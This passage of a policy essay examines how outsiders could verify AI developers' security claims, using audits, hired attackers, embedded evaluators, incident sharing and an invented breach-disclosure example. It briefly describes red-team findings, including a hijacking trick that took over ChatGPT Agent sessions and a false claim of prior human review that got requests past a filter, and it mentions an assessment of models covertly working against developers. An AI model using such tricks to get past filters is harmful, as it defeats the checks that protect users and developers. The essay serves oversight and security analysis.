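The first premise is the strongest. It holds for customers, most investors, legislators and the public. The main exceptions are the few officials whose agencies have seen an attack.

The second claim is well supported for incidents, particularly at OpenAI. It is weaker for general limits, because Anthropic has been frank about them. Most of the voluntary admissions come from Anthropic, so they give little reason to think that other developers are equally open.

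The third premise is plausible but unproven. People in experiments trust silence too much when nobody corrects them, and people outside AI companies are rarely corrected. Surveys are evidence against the premise for ordinary Americans, at least as a claim about general trust, but they don't cover the people whose decisions matter most.

The fourth is the weakest, because research on drivers shows that risk compensation is real but far from universal, and for AI the only evidence is a few suggestive episodes.

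Outsiders lack good grounds for confidence in the developers' security, but it isn't clear how many of them are confident, so the evidence supports a more modest conclusion than the critics draw. Researchers could find out how confident outsiders are with a fairly inexpensive survey. They could show half of a group of congressional staff, corporate buyers and fund managers how earlier incidents came to light, then ask the whole group how likely it is that a named developer lost weights or research secrets last year. If the half shown the incidents gave much higher estimates, the others had probably been too confident.

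## How a security claim could be checked from outside

To check a developer's security claims, someone would have to examine its systems and be free to publish findings the developer dislikes. A survey could establish only how secure outsiders think the developer is. Even small claims need an independent examination. After its models' break-ins in 2026, Anthropic said it was reducing the number of people and automated accounts that can reach model weights or customer data, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A reviewer with the access records could count the accounts before and after, but customers have only the company's statement.

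### Certificates

The security credentials that business customers most often ask for are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one day. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The auditors test samples, for example by picking 25 former employees and checking that the company closed their accounts. Customers usually get the report only after promising to keep it confidential.

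ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company must identify its risks, choose controls, and justify leaving out any of the 93 controls the standard lists. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifying firm checks the company each year. Companies usually publish the certificate but not the list of controls they left out.

In both cases the company decides which systems the auditors examine, so a clean report on a chatbot's customer database may not cover the computers that train the next model. Neither scheme specifies which attackers a system should withstand, so a certificate doesn't correspond to any of RAND's levels. An auditor who tested access to the right systems might still have caught the flaws that William Saunders described to the Senate, because both schemes cover closing off unnecessary access.

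Anthropic has a certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's approach is "informed by" standards including ISO 42001, which isn't a claim to hold the certificate. Readers can't judge from either statement how hard the weights would be to steal. Anthropic also requires suppliers that handle its data to have independent audits and recognised certificates. In April 2026, outsiders reached Mythos through a supplier. If the requirement already applied to that supplier, it did not prevent the access.

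### Hired attackers

A company can test its defences more directly by paying specialists to attack them. The company gives them a target, such as a copy of the weights, and tells as few of its own staff as possible about the test. The specialists then report whether they reached the target, how, and whether anyone noticed.

The best-documented tests of AI developers had other targets, but they show why attacking a system is a better check than reviewing a list of its controls. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI model, and took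 over the user's session in about half of their attempts. An auditor checking each control separately could easily have passed the system.

A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security systems and its monitoring of AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, in a test that METR listed in 2026. The staffing and time match RAND's description of an SL2 attacker, but an invited tester starts with advantages that an ordinary hacker lacks.

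Hired attackers can also help estimate the detection probability, *d*, which outsiders badly need. Suppose they secretly try ten times to copy a dummy file as large as a model's weights, and the company's staff notice six of the attempts. The best estimate of *d* is then 0.6, and an outsider who began with a 20 per cent chance of theft could lower it to about 9 per cent after an honest "no evidence of theft". Because ten attempts are a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. The chance of theft could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 3 per cent, but outsiders would still know much more than they do now.

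A test in which people try to steal a model's weights only estimates security against thieves who behave like the testers. If the testers reach the weights, that is strong evidence of weakness. If they fail, it mainly shows that this team couldn't reach them in the time allowed. The company normally owns the report, so it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. It could prevent this by announcing each test in advance and letting the testers publish a one-line result.

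### Confidential briefings to governments

Intelligence agencies know how foreign states attack companies, and developers know their own defences. They can share this knowledge in a confidential briefing without making it public. Officials can also ask about attacks that the developer has never heard of.

Government tests of frontier models show how much a developer can share, though they deal with misuse rather than theft. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers received unprotected versions of Claude, descriptions of how the company's filters worked, and the filters' internal scores. Testers found that claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past an early filter. Another attack led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching it. With equivalent access to the defences around the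 weights, officials could judge a security claim much better than any customer.

The public would learn little from such a briefing beyond the fact that it took place. Officials could tell the public more by publishing one sentence naming the asset, the strongest attacker they think the defences would stop, and the date. They may be reluctant because they would share the blame if they were wrong. A company can also withdraw voluntary access. ITPro has reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, the first time it had left the institute out.

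### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has since come much closer to doing this.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the missing text. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

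METR may not see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information matters for security claims because companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation after a break-in, which can make the report privileged. METR might therefore be unable to see the most informative document about a theft.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

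| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not reported | No customer data, architecture or privileged information |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Not reported | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Four months | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
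| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not reported | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Not reported | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

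Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Her point about Slack is a strong one for security, because the former researcher Gladstone AI interviewed said that OpenAI's internal chat channels mentioned a flaw that exposed the weights.

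Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor and kept the final say over much of what they examine. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until shortly before the announcement. Balesni had asked colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised, and "Nobody had a good answer".

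OpenAI did agree to some terms that make its limits on outside review visible. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

For claims about theft, what an assessment covers matters more than the terms on which it is done. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern how models behave, so every assessor could report favourably even if the weights were badly protected. METR's work at Anthropic could cover theft, since it includes incidents and practices, but its six people have a lot of material to review. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who compares them with the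 much larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks and expects that "Something goes unreviewed".

### Audits required by law

A developer can't drop a legal duty the way it can let a voluntary pilot lapse. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits from 2028. California's registry of auditors could help the public see who is qualified to do such work, but a developer could still choose the most lenient firm on it.

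An audit also needs a standard to compare the company with. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* distinguishes METR's earlier work from an audit, explaining that METR had never intended to claim that it had audited anything. For model weights, RAND's list of 262 controls for SL3 could serve as the standard. Auditors would then know what to look for, and readers would know which kind of attacker the result referred to.

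How much access auditors should get is harder to settle. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. A mandatory audit with equally vague terms could certify a developer's security every year even if the auditors had seen very little.

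Courts can go further, because they can force a company to hand over records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, but OpenAI will have to answer it under the court's rules rather than its own. Lawsuits are a poor routine check, however, because they normally come after something has gone wrong.

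### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The two companies already had a large commercial partnership. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that the companies would form a joint business group.

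On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture seems to fail that condition. It is very large and may not depend much on Anthropic, but its consultants sell Claude to clients and would be reluctant to tell them it was unsafe.

METR has a better claim to independence because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, only access to models and free use of them. Critics have still questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Like any evaluator that specialises in frontier models, METR also needs the developers' permission to do its work, so a company can punish a harsh report by refusing permission for further work. Transluce, which also takes no payment, has the same problem.

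An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the accuracy of an audit depends on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan had some plants' auditors assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and sent people to repeat some of the measurements. In 2013 they reported that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than security. But a state that already keeps a list of auditors could assign them to developers at random and pay them from a fee charged to every developer.

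### Sharing incidents, and what pilots do

Checking one company's security doesn't alert the others to threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, runs an exchange where members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, the forum announced plans in 2026 to extend the exchange to some outsiders. Members can speak more freely there than in public, but the public can't see whether a member has reported a theft.

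A plane crash in December 1974 showed the danger of keeping warnings inside one company. A TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its analysts remove names before passing anything on. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots can also see the warnings that result from the reports.

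An AI version could copy the neutral collector and the limited protection from penalties. It might have helped in 2026, when the same startup's faulty test environment affected several developers. The comparison is weaker in other respects:

- Removing names works among thousands of pilots. With so few frontier developers, the details would often identify the company.
- A report about a confusing approach doesn't help anyone crash a plane, but a report about a weak login system may help a thief.
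- Pilots know when they have nearly hit a mountain. Nobody can report a theft that nobody noticed.

Even in aviation, voluntary incident reports can't show how often mistakes happen, because pilots choose which ones to report. A similar scheme for AI would help developers fix problems more than it would help outsiders decide which developer to trust.

### What to publish, and when

The fear that detail helps attackers is a good reason to sort information instead of withholding all of it.

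| Release | What belongs there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At once, to everyone | The dates, the kind of asset, how much the thief got, whom the company told | These facts don't help anyone break in |
| To everyone, after repair | How the thief got in, how long the flaw was open, which warnings staff missed | Most of the danger ends with the repair |
| To a cleared reviewer only | Network plans, alarm settings, unrepaired flaws, evidence about suspects, training methods | These stay useful to thieves or rivals |

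A cleared reviewer is someone the government or the company has vetted to see secrets. Parts of this scheme are already in use. OpenAI published CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent about two months after the July test. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it read five passages that the public version omits and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Items in the middle row need a publication deadline, or a company could delay publication indefinitely by leaving the repair unfinished. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw. Items in the last row need a reviewer who can object publicly if a company puts something there only because it is embarrassing.

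### A worked example

Suppose that on 3 May an intruder uses an engineer's stolen login at Fenwick, an invented developer, to start copying the weights of an unreleased model. An alarm alerts staff on 5 May, and they cut the connection after about 2 per cent of the weights have left. The intruder got around the rule requiring two people's approval by using an old backup account. Fenwick keeps that system's records for only 60 days. Nobody has been hurt, so SB 53 would not require a report.

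Fenwick tells the FBI and CAISI the same day:

> Today we stopped an attempted theft of frontier model weights. We don't know who was responsible. We have attached the login records and the intruder's network addresses. Have you seen these addresses elsewhere? We plan to publish a notice on 7 May. Please tell us by tomorrow if that would harm an investigation.

On 6 May it warns other developers through a confidential exchange:

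> An intruder with a valid login reached stored weights through a backup account that did not need a second person's approval. Please check for similar accounts and for the attached addresses. Keep this within your security team until we publish the cause.

The public, including customers and investors, gets a notice on 7 May:

> Between 3 and 5 May an intruder copied about 2 per cent of the weights of an unreleased model. We noticed on 5 May and stopped the copying. We have found no sign that the intruder took customer data or research documents, but our records for the affected system go back only 60 days. We have told the FBI, CAISI and other developers. An outside reviewer will check this account, and we will publish the cause by 5 August.

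The reviewer gets the evidence, and a question to answer:

> You have the full logs, the network plan, our staff's messages about the incident, and a list of 14 similar accounts, some still open. Please check how much left our systems and whether anyone copied weights earlier. You may publish your conclusions without our approval. We may ask you to remove technical details, and you may say that we asked.

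Fenwick removes the last of the 14 accounts on 28 May and publishes a second notice a week later:

> The intruder used a backup account that we should have closed in 2025. We have removed 14 accounts of this kind. An earlier alert, on 3 May, went to a mailbox that nobody was reading. The reviewer confirmed the amount copied but could not rule out thefts before 6 March, when the surviving records begin.

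Outsiders learn from the first public notice which asset was involved, the dates, and the limits of what the company knows. The intruder learns little from it, because they already know that their connection no longer works. If the FBI were secretly watching an intruder who still had access, Fenwick would have good reason to wait. The reviewer could later confirm who had asked for the delay and how long it lasted.

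The second notice is more awkward for Fenwick because it shows that staff could have stopped the copying two days sooner, but it is also more useful for estimating the detection probability.
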